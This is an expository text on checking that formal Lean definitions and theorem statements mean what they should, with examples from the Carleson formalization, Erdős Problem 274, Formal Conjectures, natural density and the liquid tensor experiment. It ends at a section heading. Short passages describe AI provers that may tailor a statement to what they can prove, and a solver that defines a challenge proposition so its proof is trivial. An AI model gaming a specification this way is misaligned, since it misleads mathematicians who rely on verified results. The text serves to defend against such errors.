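Many concepts that Mathlib lacks are only a line or two away from ones it has. In 1966 Lennart Carleson proved that the Fourier series of a square-integrable periodic function converges to the function at almost every point. Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, describe a formal proof of a far-reaching generalization, from which they also derive a version of Carleson's own theorem. To state that version they needed one definition beyond Mathlib, the sum of the terms of the Fourier series from −N to N:

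S_N f(x) = c₋N e^(−iNx) + … + c_N e^(iNx), where cₙ = (1/2π) ∫₀^{2π} f(x) e^(−inx) dx.

The new definition, `partialFourierSum`, combines three things already in Mathlib: the finite set of integers from −N to N, the coefficients cₙ, and the functions e^(inx). A reader needs to check the range, the interval from 0 to 2π, and that Mathlib's coefficients already include the factor 1/2π. Without that factor, the partial sums of the constant function 1 would equal 2π, and the theorem would be false. The reader doesn't need to recheck the definition of an integral.

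The choices differ in what they leave readers to check and in the work they leave to the author.

| Choice | What readers must check | Generality | Proof effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library definition as it stands | That it is the intended concept, with matching conventions and acceptable default values | Usually wide, sometimes wider than the source | Lowest, since existing lemmas apply, apart from any translation between conventions |
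| Combination of library definitions | The lines that join the parts | Suited to the problem at hand | Moderate: the parts have lemmas, the combination has none |
| New definition | Every line, and how the lines interact | Up to the author, and often narrow | Highest: the author proves the basic lemmas, and an equivalence lemma before library theorems apply |

If an AI system writes the new definition, readers have more reason to check it. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) cites an expert review of a formalization by Anthropic's Claude, which found that the model was good at repairing proofs locally but wrote poor definitions and interfaces. It also cites ShadowBench, which tests how well AI systems translate research-level statements into Lean. The best system's translations compiled for 61.8% of the statements but matched the intended meaning for 11.2%. Telling an AI system to look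 for a library definition first reduces the amount of unreviewed text, though the system can still choose the wrong one.

### Erdős Problem 274: a correct definition in the wrong place

A library definition was not the safest choice for Problem 274 in Paul Erdős's list of problems, although the table suggests that it always is.

The problem concerns groups, which are collections with a reversible operation such as addition. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and shifting every element of a subgroup by the same amount gives a coset. The even numbers are a subgroup of the integers, and the odd numbers are a coset of it. An exact covering is a finite set of cosets that together contain each element of the group exactly once. The even numbers and the odd numbers form an exact covering of the integers. The even numbers, the numbers of the form 4k + 1 and the numbers of the form 4k +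 3 form another.

Erdős asked whether a group can have an exact covering by more than one coset in which all the cosets have different sizes. Herzog and Schönheim conjectured that the *indices* in such a covering can never all be different. The index of a subgroup is the number of cosets it has. In the covering of the integers by three cosets, the indices are 2, 4 and 4.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 274* preserves an early Lean version, which used Mathlib's `Partition` and required the parts to be subgroups. Although the name fits the informal problem well, `Partition` applies to many kinds of ordered collection, and its meaning depends on how elements join in each. The parts must join to give the whole, and each part may overlap the join of the others only in the smallest element. For sets, joining means taking the union and the smallest element is the empty set, so this is the usual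 notion of a partition. For subgroups, the join is the subgroup they *generate*, which contains everything one can make by combining their elements, and the smallest element is the subgroup that contains only the identity.

The numbers 0 to 5 with addition modulo 6 show the difference. The subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} share only 0, and together they generate the whole group, because 3 + 4 is 1 modulo 6 and adding 1 repeatedly gives everything else. They are therefore a partition of the group under Mathlib's definition. But they are not an exact covering, because neither contains 1 or 5 and both contain 0. Since their sizes, 2 and 3, are different, they satisfied every condition in the formal version of Erdős's question.

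Real exact coverings, however, could not satisfy this version. It required each part to be a subgroup, which excluded cosets such as the odd numbers, and two subgroups are never disjoint because both contain the identity. Its condition that each part be a coset added nothing, since every subgroup is a coset of itself.

The same file stated the Herzog–Schönheim conjecture with `Partition`. Under that definition the example modulo 6 refutes it, since the indices are 3 and 2. The kernel would have accepted this refutation, even though it had no bearing on the real conjecture. The formal question was also faulty because it was about whether a fixed group had a suitable covering, so no single yes-or-no answer could be right for every group. The group modulo 6 satisfied the condition, but a group with two elements did not.

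The contributors wrote a new structure, `Group.ExactCovering`, which consists of a finite list of subgroups with an element to shift each one by. It requires the shifted subgroups to be disjoint and their union to be the whole group. (It also requires each subgroup to be nonempty, which is always true.) A mathematician can compare these conditions with the informal definition line by line. The docstring records why `Partition` on subgroups was wrong. `Partition` on sets would have had the right meaning, but according to the docstring, a plain set doesn't have an index, so the author would have had to keep recovering the subgroup behind each set.

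The new definition was safer because all of its conditions are visible and use familiar set operations. The meaning of `Partition` depends on how Mathlib joins subgroups, which someone reading the statement would not see.

Google DeepMind's *Herzog–Schönheim conjecture* now uses the new structure too, with the conclusion that two of the subgroups have the same index. Mathlib gives a subgroup of infinite index the default index 0, so two such subgroups would satisfy the conclusion only because of this default. A Mathlib theorem rules this out. If finitely many cosets cover a group, the cosets of infinite index can be removed and the rest still cover it. No coset can be removed from an exact covering, because no other coset contains its elements, so every index is finite.

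### Keeping the trusted part small

Some theorems need many new definitions. Becker and colleagues formalized a general theorem about spaces in which doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its size by at most a fixed factor. The theorem also involves families of functions with five properties that link them to the balls, and a particular kind of averaging integral. Mathlib had no definitions for most of this. The finished project had about 35,600 lines of Lean, excluding blank lines and comments.

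The project's members put the statements of the main theorems, and all the definitions they need, into one file of 170 lines, about half a percent of the code. A reader who checks those lines and trusts Mathlib knows what the theorems mean and can skip the rest, as Pollack advised. About a quarter of the lines are basic definitions that the members will soon submit to Mathlib, where reviewers will examine them again.

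For this to work, the theorem the project proved has to be the one in the file. Becker and colleagues check this with `comparator`, which compares a "Solution" file containing the proof with the trusted "Challenge" file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, the program builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result. It then confirms that every definition the statement depends on is the same in both files. If the solution used a stricter definition under the same name, the comparison would fail even if the two theorems looked identical. Finally, the program checks the axioms and runs the proof through Lean's kernel.

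The guarantee holds only if the user trusts everything the Challenge file imports and has not compiled the Solution file beforehand, since hostile code could have altered the Challenge. The sandbox and the kernel must also work correctly, although the user can add a second, independent kernel so that an error gets through only if both kernels fail.

A challenge that leaves a definition for the solver to fill in needs a further check. Suppose the solver must determine whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by defining a proposition `ChallengeSolution` and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The challenge's author expects the definition to be "true" or "false", but a solver can define it as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the proof immediate. `comparator` would accept this, so its documentation requires a person or another program to check every definition the solver supplies.

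Reading the small file can also reveal that a theorem differs from what its name suggests. The formal theorem `classical_carleson` assumes that the function is continuous, while Carleson's 1966 theorem covers all square-integrable functions. Becker and colleagues point this out themselves. `comparator` could not have detected the difference, because the continuity condition is in the trusted file.

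They also offer the classical theorem as some evidence that the general one is correctly stated, since it follows from the general one and its statement needs only one definition outside Mathlib, `partialFourierSum`. This is good evidence that the new definitions are strong enough to be useful on the real line, but weaker evidence about other spaces, where a condition that is too strict could exclude intended cases.

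### The "for Mathlib" folder

Projects often keep definitions they intend to contribute to Mathlib in a separate folder, usually named something like `ForMathlib`. *Formal Conjectures* traces the practice back to the liquid tensor experiment, an earlier Lean project. Its own folder has 251 files, which include definitions of the density of a set of natural numbers, Latin squares, Turing machines and many measurements of graphs.

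*Formal Conjectures* gives several reasons for not submitting everything to Mathlib straight away. A new conjecture that needs a missing definition would have to wait for Mathlib's review, a monthly release, and the repository's update to that release. Some definitions are too specialized, and Mathlib's reviewers would want a more general version at once. It may also take time to find a good form for a whole new theory, which is easier to change while few people depend on it.

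For someone judging a statement, a definition in such a folder still counts as new, because the repository's own reviewers have read it but Mathlib's have not. The folder's name means only that the definition is intended for Mathlib. Such a definition still has advantages over one placed next to the only theorem that needs it. Several statements can share it, people who know the library can find it easily, and it usually comes with basic lemmas. In the density files, these include a proof that a larger set never has a smaller density and a calculation of the density of the even numbers.

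Mathlib may accept such a definition in a more general form or with a different default value, and the project then has to replace its own version. A lemma proving the two equivalent in the cases the project uses would show that its theorems have kept their meaning. Deleting the old definition and repairing whatever breaks takes less work, but a changed meaning can then go unnoticed, as it could with `ContDiff`.

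### Using a statement that others wrote before the proof

A person who claims a proof can also use a formal statement that someone else has already published instead of writing one. Doing so has become important for AI-generated proofs, because a system that writes both the statement and the proof may settle on a statement it can prove.

Three mathematical claims from 2026 relied on formal statements from the Formal Conjectures repository. With Claude's help, Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. Alpöge also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, the question of whether the six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure. Formal proofs of statements already in the repository confirmed both results. OpenAI announced a proof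 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Its formal version used the repository's statement, with changes only to imports, attributes, namespace and notation.

Epoch AI applies the same idea to a set of Erdős problems for testing AI systems. Each problem has a fixed Lean statement, and a system must prove either the statement or its negation. Jana and colleagues report that Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem also used target statements supplied by mathematicians.

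Writing the formal statement before the proof protects against deliberate or accidental tailoring of the statement to the proof. Suppose someone announces a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and writes the formal statement afterwards, for real numbers, with a determinant that is "nonzero everywhere" instead of "a nonzero constant". Sergey Pinchuk found a counterexample to that version in 1994. The wording differs by only a few words, so someone could make the change without noticing. If the target statement is already published, `comparator` can confirm that the definitions match, and small adaptations such as OpenAI's are much easier to check.

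It does not protect against a mistake in the published statement. Suppose the repository's contributors had stated the Jacobian conjecture for all number systems with addition, multiplication and division. These include arithmetic modulo a prime p, where the map x ↦ x − xᵖ has derivative 1 but sends both 0 and 1 to 0. A short, valid but worthless disproof would have met a target that had been public for months. Because the contributors themselves would have made the error, their independence from the prover would not have helped.

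The repository's version of Erdős Problem 124 at first contained an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended. Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to prove that version. A proof that relied on the extra hypothesis would have established a weaker theorem. Aristotle's proof didn't need it, so the result still held after the statement was corrected, but nothing in the method guaranteed this. A later audit of 100 of the repository's statements found 14 that were not faithful, though most of those errors did not make the problem easier.

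When AI systems try thousands of statements, errors of this kind are more common among the solved statements than in the whole collection, because a misstated problem is often much easier to prove or refute than the intended one. The repository's maintainers have found that inspecting the output of automated provers mainly turns up misstated problems, so they check any proof of an open conjecture by hand before accepting that it settles the intended problem.

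A faithful formal statement may still be narrower than the headline. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four alternatives, and OpenAI claimed the two in which an external force acts on the fluid. Proving those would not settle whether the fluid can break down without a force.

Anyone using an older statement should also check its version. The repository's maintainers publish frozen snapshots, each tied to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib, and correct errors only in the next snapshot. A proof can therefore match a snapshot exactly and still prove a statement that the maintainers have since withdrawn as wrong.

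## Writing sanity lemmas for a new definition

An author who has searched the library without success has to write a definition and then find out whether it is right. Natural density is a useful example, because it is easy to explain and easy to get slightly wrong. The natural density of a set A of natural numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 0 to N − 1 that belong to A:

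d(A) = lim |A ∩ {0, …, N − 1}| / N.

The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of 3 have density 1/3. The square numbers have density 0, because only about √N of the numbers below N are squares. Some sets have no density, because the share of numbers below N that they contain does not converge as N grows.

In November 2025, Mathlib had no definition of natural density, and Ling (2025) asked for one in *natural density*. Yaël Dillies replied that there were many ways to formalize it, and that he and Bhavik Mehta had spent two years collecting ideas about which was best. Mehta thought the version in the Formal Conjectures repository, which grew out of his own earlier work, was reasonably good.

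### A definition and two wrong versions

A short definition for natural numbers combines notions that Mathlib already has.

```lean
noncomputable def share (A : Set ℕ) (N : ℕ) : ℝ :=
  (A ∩ Set.Iio N).ncard / N

def HasDensity (A : Set ℕ) (d : ℝ) : Prop :=
  Filter.Tendsto (share A) Filter.atTop (nhds d)
```

`Set.Iio N` is the set of numbers below N, and `ncard` counts the elements of a set. The last line means that the share tends to d as N grows. `ncard` returns the default value 0 for infinite sets, which is harmless here because only finitely many numbers lie below N.

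In the *rounding version*, the author declares the share as a natural number and converts it to a real number afterwards, so Lean divides in the natural numbers and rounds down. The share is 1 if A contains every number below N, and 0 otherwise. If A is missing a number, the share is 0 for every N above that number. This version therefore gives density 1 to the set of all natural numbers and 0 to every other set.

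In the *upper-density version*, the author replaces the limit with the limsup, the largest value that the shares keep coming arbitrarily close to, however far out one looks. This is tempting because every set has a limsup, so the function needs no special cases. Mathematicians use this function too, under the name "upper density", but it is wrong as a definition of natural density.

### Unfolding checks

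The weakest sanity lemmas are true by definition. Lean proves them with `rfl`, which expands the definitions and compares the two sides. For example, one such lemma states that `HasDensity A d` means that `share A` tends to d. Each wrong version of the definition has a corresponding lemma that is equally valid. The lemmas that Lean generates with `@[simps]` also just unfold definitions.

An unfolding check can catch a misunderstanding about Lean if the author writes out the expected expression in full. For the share, that expression is `((A ∩ Set.Iio N).ncard : ℝ) / (N : ℝ)`, which converts both numbers to reals before dividing. `rfl` proves that this equals `share A N` as defined above, but it fails for the rounding version. The check can't expose the mistake in the upper-density version, because the share is correct there and the mistake comes later.

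### Examples and non-examples

An example is an object the definition should apply to. For density, an obvious example is the set of even numbers, which should have density 1/2. The rounding version does not give this value.

An example would also have exposed the error in the definition Ling first posted. It counted the different values among the first n terms of a sequence, such as the primes in order, and divided that count by n. In a sequence without repetitions, the first n terms have n different values, so the density is always 1. Ling wanted to prove that the primes have density 0, which was false under this definition. Five minutes later, Ling posted a correction that counts the numbers from 1 to n that occur anywhere in the sequence.

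Examples alone can't expose a definition that is too broad, because every correct example is still provable. `MyPrime` holds of every prime, so proving it for a thousand primes would not reveal that it also holds of 1. In the extreme case, an author could define `HasDensity A d` as `True` and then prove every example on the list, including that the even numbers have density 1/2 and that the squares have density 0.

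A more realistic mistake is to require the share to be close to d for *infinitely many* N rather than *all sufficiently large* N. In Lean, the two conditions differ by one symbol. If a set has a density, this broader definition gives it that density and no other, so all the examples pass.

Showing the difference requires a set without a density. Let B consist of the blocks of numbers from 4ᵏ up to but not including 2·4ᵏ, which are 1, then 4 to 7, then 16 to 31, and so on. At the end of a block, B contains 1 + 4 + … + 4ᵏ = (4ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/3 of the 2·4ᵏ numbers so far, a share of about 2/3. By the start of the next block, N has doubled and B has gained no members, so the share has fallen to about 1/3. For example, the share is 21/32 at N = 32 and 21/64 at N = 64. It keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3 in smaller and smaller steps, so under the broader definition *every* number from 1/3 to 2/3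 is a density of B. The non-example "B does not have density 1/2" exposes the mistake.

### Boundary cases and known values

Boundary cases include zero, the empty set and objects with only one element. Default values often apply in these cases, which informal texts often leave out.

At N = 0, Lean calculates the share as 0/0 = 0. One wrong term doesn't affect a limit, but it can change an infimum, the largest number that is no bigger than any of the terms. Mathlib defines the Schnirelmann density of a set A as the infimum of |A ∩ {1, …, n}|/n over all n > 0. The documentation in Imperial College London's *Schnirelmann density* explains that n = 0 must be excluded because this density is very sensitive to small values. If n = 0 were included, the term 0/0 = 0 would give every set density 0, and the lemma that the set of all natural numbers has density 1 would fail.

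*Formal Conjectures* records a mistake in a definition of groups with polynomial growth. The growth function counts the elements one can reach by combining at most n generators, and the definition required this count to be at most C·nᵈ for every n. At n = 0 the count is 1, because of the identity, but C·0ᵈ is 0 for every d above 0. The exponent therefore had to be 0, which makes the bound a constant and excludes every infinite group. Even the integers under addition, an easy example of polynomial growth with a count of 2n + 1, would have failed the definition. The correction, also shown in *Formal Conjectures*, requires the bound only for n > 0.

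The hypotheses of a sanity lemma can also show where a definition stops behaving as expected. Google DeepMind's *FormalConjectures.ForMathlib.Data.Set.Density* defines density for sets in many kinds of ordered collection. Its lemma that the whole collection has density 1 assumes the collection has at least two elements. If there is only one, nothing lies below it, so the density is computed as 0/0, which Lean treats as 0.

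Known values are examples whose answers are in the literature. They are most useful when plausible mistakes would change the answer. If an author accidentally counts the numbers *outside* A, the even numbers still have density 1/2, but the multiples of 3 have density 2/3 instead of 1/3, so they are a better single test. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the first terms of each sequence, which an author can turn directly into tests. Known values also work for more abstract notions. For example, the liquid tensor experiment used a computation to test its definition of Ext, a notion from algebra.

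### Laws

A law applies to every object of some kind, so it covers cases the author has not thought of. Natural density has several familiar laws. A set never has a smaller density than one of its subsets. If two sets have densities and no elements in common, the density of their union is the sum of their densities. Shifting every element by the same amount does not change the density. If A has density d, its complement (all the numbers not in A) has density 1 − d.

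The upper-density version satisfies the law about larger sets and gives the right value for every set that has a density, so adding more such sets as examples would never expose the error. The complement rule exposes it. For every N > 0, the shares of A and its complement add up to 1, so the complement's share is highest when A's share is lowest. For B, the lowest share is about 1/3, so the complement has upper density 2/3. B itself also has upper density 2/3, so the two upper densities add up to 4/3 instead of 1.

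An author who tried to prove the complement rule for this version would get stuck needing the upper and lower densities of A to be equal, which holds exactly when A has a density. This is because the upper density of the complement is 1 minus the *lower* density of A, the smallest value that A's shares keep approaching. Gouëzel proves the correct rule, which relates the lower density of a set to the upper density of its complement, in *Theory Asymptotic_Density*, an Isabelle file that defines upper and lower density.

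A law for a relation such as `HasDensity` can rule out many false values at once. Google DeepMind has a lemma that if S is contained in T, S has density α and T has density β, then α ≤ β. When S and T are the same set, the lemma gives α ≤ β and, with the two densities swapped, β ≤ α, so no set can have two different densities. This excludes the definition that is always true and the one that allows B every density from 1/3 to 2/3.

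### Equivalence lemmas and characterization theorems

An equivalence lemma connects a new definition to another definition of the same concept. For density, Gouëzel proves that if the shares converge to l, the upper and lower densities both equal l, and another lemma in the file proves the converse. Neither the rounding version nor the upper-density version would satisfy this equivalence, as the even numbers and B show.

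The two definitions should be independent enough not to contain the same mistake. The density of an infinite set with elements a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … is also the limit of n/aₙ. An equivalence lemma between the two forms could catch a mistake in the counting. But an author who wrote limsup in both could prove them equivalent even though both were wrong.

An equivalence lemma can cover only a special case, for example by showing that a new general notion agrees with Mathlib's notion on finite sets. The other cases then remain untested, which matters because authors often define something more generally than they need. In *Strategies for testing theorem statements are correct* (Petrin, 2024), Violeta Hernández mentioned that Mathlib's `StrictOrder.cof` was not the right notion of cofinality for partial orders. It had caused little trouble because the library used it only for well-orders.

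Characterization theorems are the strongest kind of sanity lemma, since they leave no room for a different notion. Gouëzel's file contains two facts that characterize upper density:

- If the upper density of A is less than l, then A has fewer than l·n elements below n for all sufficiently large n.
- If A has at most l·n elements below n for all sufficiently large n, then its upper density is at most l.

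Only one function can have both properties. Suppose u and v both have them and u(A) < v(A) for some set A. Choose a number l with u(A) < l < v(A). Since u(A) < l, the first property for u means that A eventually has fewer than l·n elements below n. The second property for v then gives v(A) ≤ l, which contradicts l < v(A).

Hernández gave another example, `ONote.opow`, a complicated algorithm that calculates powers of certain infinite ordinal numbers. One theorem shows that the result represents the correct power, and another shows that it is in normal form. Each of these ordinals has only one normal form, so the two theorems fully determine the output. A reader who trusts Mathlib's general definition of ordinal powers doesn't need to follow the algorithm.

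A wrong definition can satisfy every law in a list that seems to characterize the right one. For example, suppose a definition of density measures the share of A only in the windows from 4ᵏ up to but not including 4ᵏ + k, as k grows. It gives the right densities to finite sets, the even numbers and the set of all natural numbers, and it satisfies all the laws above. But it gives the union of the windows density 1, while the natural density of that union is 0, since only k(k − 1)/2 of its elements lie below 4ᵏ.

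### Choosing tests against plausible mistakes

An author need not look for a test against the window definition, because nobody would write it by accident. The rounding and upper-density versions are easy mistakes to make. Someone might also pick Mathlib's Schnirelmann density because of its name. This density is at most 1 − 1/k for any set that lacks k, so it is 0 for any set that lacks 1, such as the even numbers.

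The table shows how these definitions do on eight tests, with results that are wrong for natural density in bold.

| Test | Natural density | Rounding version | Upper-density version | Schnirelmann density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any finite set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All natural numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even numbers | 1/2 | **0** | 1/2 | **0** |
| All numbers except 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | **0** |
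| A larger set never has a smaller density | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Complement has density 1 − d | Holds | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** |
| The blocks B | None | **0** | **2/3** | **1/3** |

All three wrong definitions pass the first three tests and the law about larger sets, even though these look like a reasonable test suite. The complement rule alone rules out all three. The number of sanity lemmas is therefore a poor measure of how well an author has tested a definition.

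Sanity lemmas work better when the author imagines plausible wrong definitions and chooses tests that they would fail. The author can ask what would happen with another number type, a different order of quantifiers, a strict inequality in place of a non-strict one, a missing clause, or a closely related concept. Some variations are harmless. For example, counting from 1 to N instead of from 0 to N − 1 changes the count by at most 1, which doesn't affect the limit, so no test needs to distinguish the two.

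Published test suites can have gaps of this sort. In 2025, Google DeepMind's density file had seven lemmas about `HasDensity`. They cover the empty set, finite sets, the whole collection, the even numbers, the law about larger sets, the fact that a density is never negative, and the fact that a set of positive density is infinite. Upper density satisfies all seven. The definition correctly uses a limit, and upper density is defined separately beside it, so a reader can see the difference. But if someone later replaced the limit with a limsup by mistake and repaired the proofs, all seven statements would still be true, while a lemma about complements would become false.

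### What to do about sets with no density

`HasDensity A d` is a relation between a set and a number, so anyone who claims that A has density d also claims that the density exists. For B, the relation holds for no d, which matches ordinary usage.

The relation takes some care to negate, because a set such as B can fail to have density 0 without having positive density. Google DeepMind has a separate definition, `HasPosDensity`, which requires a positive number α such that the set has density α. Relations are also clumsy in calculations, because the author can't write d(A) + d(C) without first naming the two densities and assuming that they exist.

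A function `density A` would be easier to write, but it needs a default value for sets like B. If the default is 0, then `density B` = 0 even though B contains between a third and two thirds of the numbers up to any large N, so `density A` = 0 no longer means that A is sparse. A theorem about all sets with `density A` = 0 could then be false even though the intended theorem is true.

Default values also break laws. The union of B and the even numbers has no density, so it gets the default 0, which violates monotonicity because the even numbers alone have density 1/2. A default of 1/2 would make the complement rule hold for every set, since a set has a density exactly when its complement does, but monotonicity would still fail. The multiples of 4 that lie in B have no density and would get 1/2, while the set of all multiples of 4 has density 1/4. No default satisfies both laws without extra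 hypotheses. If a law's proof needs a hypothesis such as "A has a density", the hypothesis should stay in the lemma as a warning to users.

Mathlib often provides both a relation and a function. For derivatives, these are `HasDerivAt` and `deriv`, which returns 0 where no derivative exists. An author could do the same for density and prove that `density A = d` whenever `HasDensity A d` holds. Statements in which existence matters should use the relation. Gouëzel avoids the problem of nonexistent densities by working with upper and lower density, which exist for every set. That is the right choice when the informal theorem is about upper density, as many theorems in number theory are.

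### Tools for proving and refuting tests

Lean's `decide` tactic proves a claim by running an algorithm that settles it, and the kernel checks the result. For example, it can prove that exactly five of the numbers from 0 to 9 are even. *Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to supply tests with new definitions and reports that `decide` and similar tools can prove many of these tests. A faster variant, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and adds an axiom that the result is correct, so the repository's rules for evaluating AI provers exclude it.

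No algorithm can decide every claim about limits, so `decide` can't prove that the even numbers have density 1/2. The tactic is still useful if the author separates the finite part of a definition from the infinite part. The rounding mistake is already visible at N = 10, where the share of even numbers should be 5/10 but comes out as 0.

Plausible looks for counterexamples by trying random values. Lean's *Plausible* page illustrates this with the false claim that two lists of numbers are equal if they have the same length, for which the tool finds the counterexample [0] and [1]. Lean must be able to check the claim for each sample, and for a new type of object the author has to define how to generate, simplify and print samples.

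Passing such a test does not prove the claim. The Lean 3 version, called `slim_check`, reported success after a hundred samples that satisfied the hypotheses had passed. The Lean community's *Finding counterexamples automatically using slim_check* explains that the tactic then behaved like `admit`, which accepts a claim without proof. An author still needs to prove the claim before treating it as a lemma.

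Plausible could expose the rounding version if the author tested whether the share of the multiples of k and the share of all other numbers always add up to 1. With k = 2 and N = 2, both shares are 0. This test could not expose the upper-density version, because the exact shares add up to 1 for every positive N and the rule fails only in the limit.

Isabelle's users have had stronger tools of this kind for longer. Quickcheck is light enough to run in the background while the user types. The original version tested conjectures only on random values. *The New Quickcheck for Isabelle* (Bulwahn, 2012) describes the addition of systematic testing of all small values and symbolic testing, which works with partly specified values. An author can also keep a test in the project permanently by writing `quickcheck[expect = no_counterexample]`, which Weisberger found works when Isabelle builds the project.

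Isabelle also has Nitpick, which, unlike Quickcheck, doesn't need executable formulas, as Blanchette explained when announcing its first stable version. It translates the problem for a program that searches for finite structures. It approximates infinite types with finite subsets, according to *Nitpick* (2013), so it is poorly suited to a concept like density, which depends on what happens at infinity.

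Nitpick can also find examples, which makes it useful against vacuous definitions. For a new algebraic structure, the Isabelle manual for Nitpick recommends stating "False" as a lemma under the structure's axioms and running Nitpick to refute it. Nitpick can refute the lemma only by finding a structure that satisfies all the axioms, which shows that the definition is not vacuous. If it fails, the axioms may contradict one another, or the search may have missed a suitable structure.

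In *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, Bayer (2024) wrote that Isabelle's tools had saved a great deal of time. Henrik Böving replied in July 2024 that, as far as he knew, Lean had nothing comparable. Jannis Limperg thought that nobody was working on such a tool because it would take a great deal of work for little academic reward. That autumn Böving, who had written most of the Lean 4 version of `slim_check`, moved it out of Mathlib, and it became Plausible. Mike Hicks had found almost no projects on GitHub that used it. Bayer pointed out that this could be misleading, because people who find a counterexample correct their lemma and delete the call to the tool.

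### Asking for a refutation

When a definition states a whole claim, an author can test it by trying to refute it. Petrin gave a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with "and" where "implies" belonged, so the statement was true only if all natural numbers were positive. The number 0 is a counterexample, and Petrin proved the negation in a few lines.

Petrin, who had a background in software, also wanted tests that one could write before the definition. One idea was to assume the definition of Fermat's Last Theorem and derive that 1ⁿ + 1ⁿ never equals 1ⁿ. This can't distinguish the right version from the wrong one, because 2 ≠ 1 without any assumptions. Even deriving a better conclusion wouldn't reveal that a statement is too strong, since a false statement implies everything. Trying to refute the statement or one of its easy special cases can reveal this. Deriving consequences is useful for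 detecting a statement that is too weak, because an expected consequence may not follow.

AI provers can do some of this work. The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures repository run AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, on new submissions before merging them, to catch misstatements. A disproof of an easy special case may mean that a definition is wrong, so *Formal Conjectures* includes simple variants alongside the open problems.

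Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained language models to find counterexamples. Their model first looks for a counterexample in ordinary language, then writes a Lean proof that it works. To create training problems, they took known theorems, removed a hypothesis from each, and asked for an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion. This produced about 575,000 candidate problems, some of which may have no solution because the theorem holds without the removed hypothesis. On three new benchmarks, one of which tested how well models check machine-translated statements, the trained model solved 47% to 74% more problems at the first attempt than the strongest competitor.

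Such a model can look for counterexamples that random testing can't reach. To refute the complement rule for upper density, it would have to construct a set like B and prove facts about two limsups. If Lean accepts the refutation, the author can rely on it as much as on any other proof. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the model may have missed a counterexample.

### An order of work

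For a definition of ordinary size, the following order avoids spending time on proofs before the cheap tests have had a chance to fail.

1. Write down a few plausible wrong versions, including any neighbouring concept with a similar name.
2. Work out on paper what each version gives for some simple objects, and keep the objects on which it differs from the correct definition.
3. Run `decide`, Plausible or an AI prover on the parts that they can handle, and ask for refutations as well as proofs.
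4. Prove at least one example, one non-example and one boundary case.
5. Prove a law that the wrong versions would break. If the proof needs an unexpected hypothesis, look for an object that shows why.
6. Prove an equivalence lemma with an independent definition, or a characterization theorem if the concept has one.
7. Keep the lemmas next to the definition, so that they compile with every later change.

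For natural density, steps 4 to 6 could cover the multiples of 3, the blocks B, the empty set, the complement rule, and the equivalence with upper and lower density.

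## The definition checks in the liquid tensor experiment

The liquid tensor experiment, a Lean project that ended in 2022, proved a theorem whose statement depended on several thousand definitions, whereas natural density needs only two short ones. After completing the proof, the project's members had to convince themselves and other mathematicians that the theorem's definitions were right.

Peter Scholze set the challenge in December 2020. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem that he called perhaps his most important to date, but he believed nobody else had dared to look at the details. He also expected people to use the result without rereading the proof, so a mistake could have gone unnoticed. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) reports that Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the project, which finished on 14 July 2022.

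### A theorem about something being zero

For real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, the theorem is that

Extⁱ(M(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

S is a profinite set, M(S) is a space of measures on S that depends on p′, and V is a p-Banach space, a real vector space with an unusual notion of length.

Ext describes ways of building larger groups out of smaller ones. For abelian groups A and B, in which the order of addition doesn't matter, an extension of A by B is an abelian group that contains B and becomes A when every element of B is treated as zero. There is always a trivial extension, which consists of pairs of one element from A and one from B. As nLab's *Ext* explains, Ext¹(A, B) classifies the extensions, and Ext¹(A, B) = 0 means that the trivial one is the only one. If A and B are both Z/2, the numbers 0 and 1 with addition modulo 2, the extensions are the group of pairs and Z/4. Z/4 contains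 {0, 2}, and treating 2 as zero leaves only "even" and "odd". Ext¹(Z/2, Z/2) therefore has two elements. Ext⁰(A, B) is Hom(A, B), the group of maps from A to B that respect addition, and Ext², Ext³ and so on measure more complicated ways of linking the groups.

In Lean, the conclusion is `∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0`. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* recalls a joke among the project's members that they might have "accidentally" defined Ext to be always zero, which would have made the theorem trivial. A mistake that made every condensed abelian group zero would have had the same effect.

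Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, considered such mistakes rare, because people who write an honest proof are guided by their own understanding of the objects. The length of the project is also evidence against the crudest error, defining Ext to be zero, since the proof would then have taken one line instead of a year and a half. A subtler error could still have gone unnoticed.

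### From reading to examples

In slides for a later talk, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Commelin called a manual check of all the definitions and notation unrealistic. Scholze agreed, and thought it easier for a person to see that a proof contains enough ideas than to be certain of every definition in the statement. His confidence came from the first half of the project, when he watched the others translate his manuscript line by line and catch small slips. The second half, which built the general machinery around that argument, added nothing to his confidence, which he joked had already reached 100%.

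Four days after the proof was finished, Commelin (2022) described in *examples* two ideas for collecting evidence that the definitions were correct. His own was to move every definition that the statement needed into a separate directory, which could have become messy. The Carleson project later did something similar, putting its trusted definitions into one file. Topaz instead suggested a folder of examples, with proofs that the project's objects are what a mathematician would expect. Commelin and Topaz compare this method to the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. The folder eventually held five short files, written for mathematicians with little experience of Lean.

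### The real numbers and profinite sets

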